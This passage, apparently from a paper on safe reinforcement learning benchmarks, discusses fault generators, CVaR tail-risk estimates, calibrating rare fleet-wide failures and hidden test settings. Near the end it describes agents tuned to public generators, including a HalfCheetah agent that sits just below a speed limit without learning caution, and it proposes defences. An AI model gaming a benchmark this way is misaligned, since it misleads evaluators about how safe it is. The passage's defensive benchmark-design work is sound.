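Suppose a fault affects 10% of steps on average. If it occurs independently at each step with probability 0.1, a 200-step episode has 20 faulty steps on average and a CVaR at 0.1 of about 28. If instead one episode in ten is faulty at every step and the rest have no faults, the average is still 20 but the CVaR is 200. An experimenter could make this change without altering the task, the policy or the type of fault.

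The agent can't influence when these faults occur. It can only limit the harm, for instance by keeping further away from people in case its next movement goes wrong. A generator that modeled wear and damage would also need to make faults more likely after rough use.

### Objections to realistic generators

Joint failures are often too rare to calibrate on. A company that saw three fleet-wide shocks in 1,000 days could estimate a probability of 0.3% per day, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.88%. Suppose each shock stops half of a fleet of 100 robots, and each robot fails on 1% of days overall, whatever the shock probability. CVaR at 0.01 is then about 18 failed robots for the central estimate, but about 7 at the low end of the interval and 45 at the high end.

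The best response is to test the whole range of shock probabilities. If one controller has the lower tail cost throughout, its advantage does not depend on the exact probability. If the ranking changes at 0.4%, the report should say so, and the company then knows to measure whether the real probability is above or below that value. Setting the probability to zero would also be a guess, and a wrong one, because three shocks have been observed.

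Theory can reduce the amount of data needed. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026) separates a joint extreme into its overall size and its mix across components. It uses a known mathematical form for the size and trains a neural network on the largest observations to learn the mix. This gives the network less to learn, but the estimate depends on the chosen form holding beyond the data.

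Several dependence structures can fit the same records, as frailty and long stays do in the calibration above. When the fits are almost equally good, choosing the best one would give a false impression of certainty. The experimenter can instead keep all the versions that fit and compare the methods in each. If the ranking differs between versions, the experimenter can also use them to decide which data to collect. For example, recording the length of each stay in a hazard takes much less work than running thousands of extra episodes.

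Critics can also argue that a complex generator makes assumptions harder to find. This one has about a dozen numerical settings as well as its hazard functions, and the interaction between frailty and repeated violations shows that two settings that look harmless can easily cause problems together. Publishing the settings and switching off one part at a time makes their effects visible. Simple tests with known answers are still the best way to find programming errors, so an experimenter should run those first.

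Learned generators are harder to inspect. Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different points in training, can look equally good overall and still give different tail risks. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026) reduces this instability by combining samples from several checkpoints. Combining samples cannot correct an error that all the checkpoints share, so a comparison with real data not used in training is still necessary.

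Developers can tune a method to any generator they can download. A HalfCheetah agent that settles just below a published speed limit may have learned that limit but little about caution. To make such tuning harder, benchmark organisers could publish the algorithm and the permitted ranges but keep the test settings private. They should also withhold at least one kind of dependence, since a method tuned to frailty may do well at every value of $k$ and still fail when violations cause further violations.

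Outsiders cannot check private tests for mistakes, and developers who submit many versions can gradually learn the hidden settings from their scores. Limiting the number of submissions makes the settings harder to learn. To catch mistakes, the organisers could ask an independent group to check the hidden generators beforehand, then publish the generators after the comparison and use new ones the next time.
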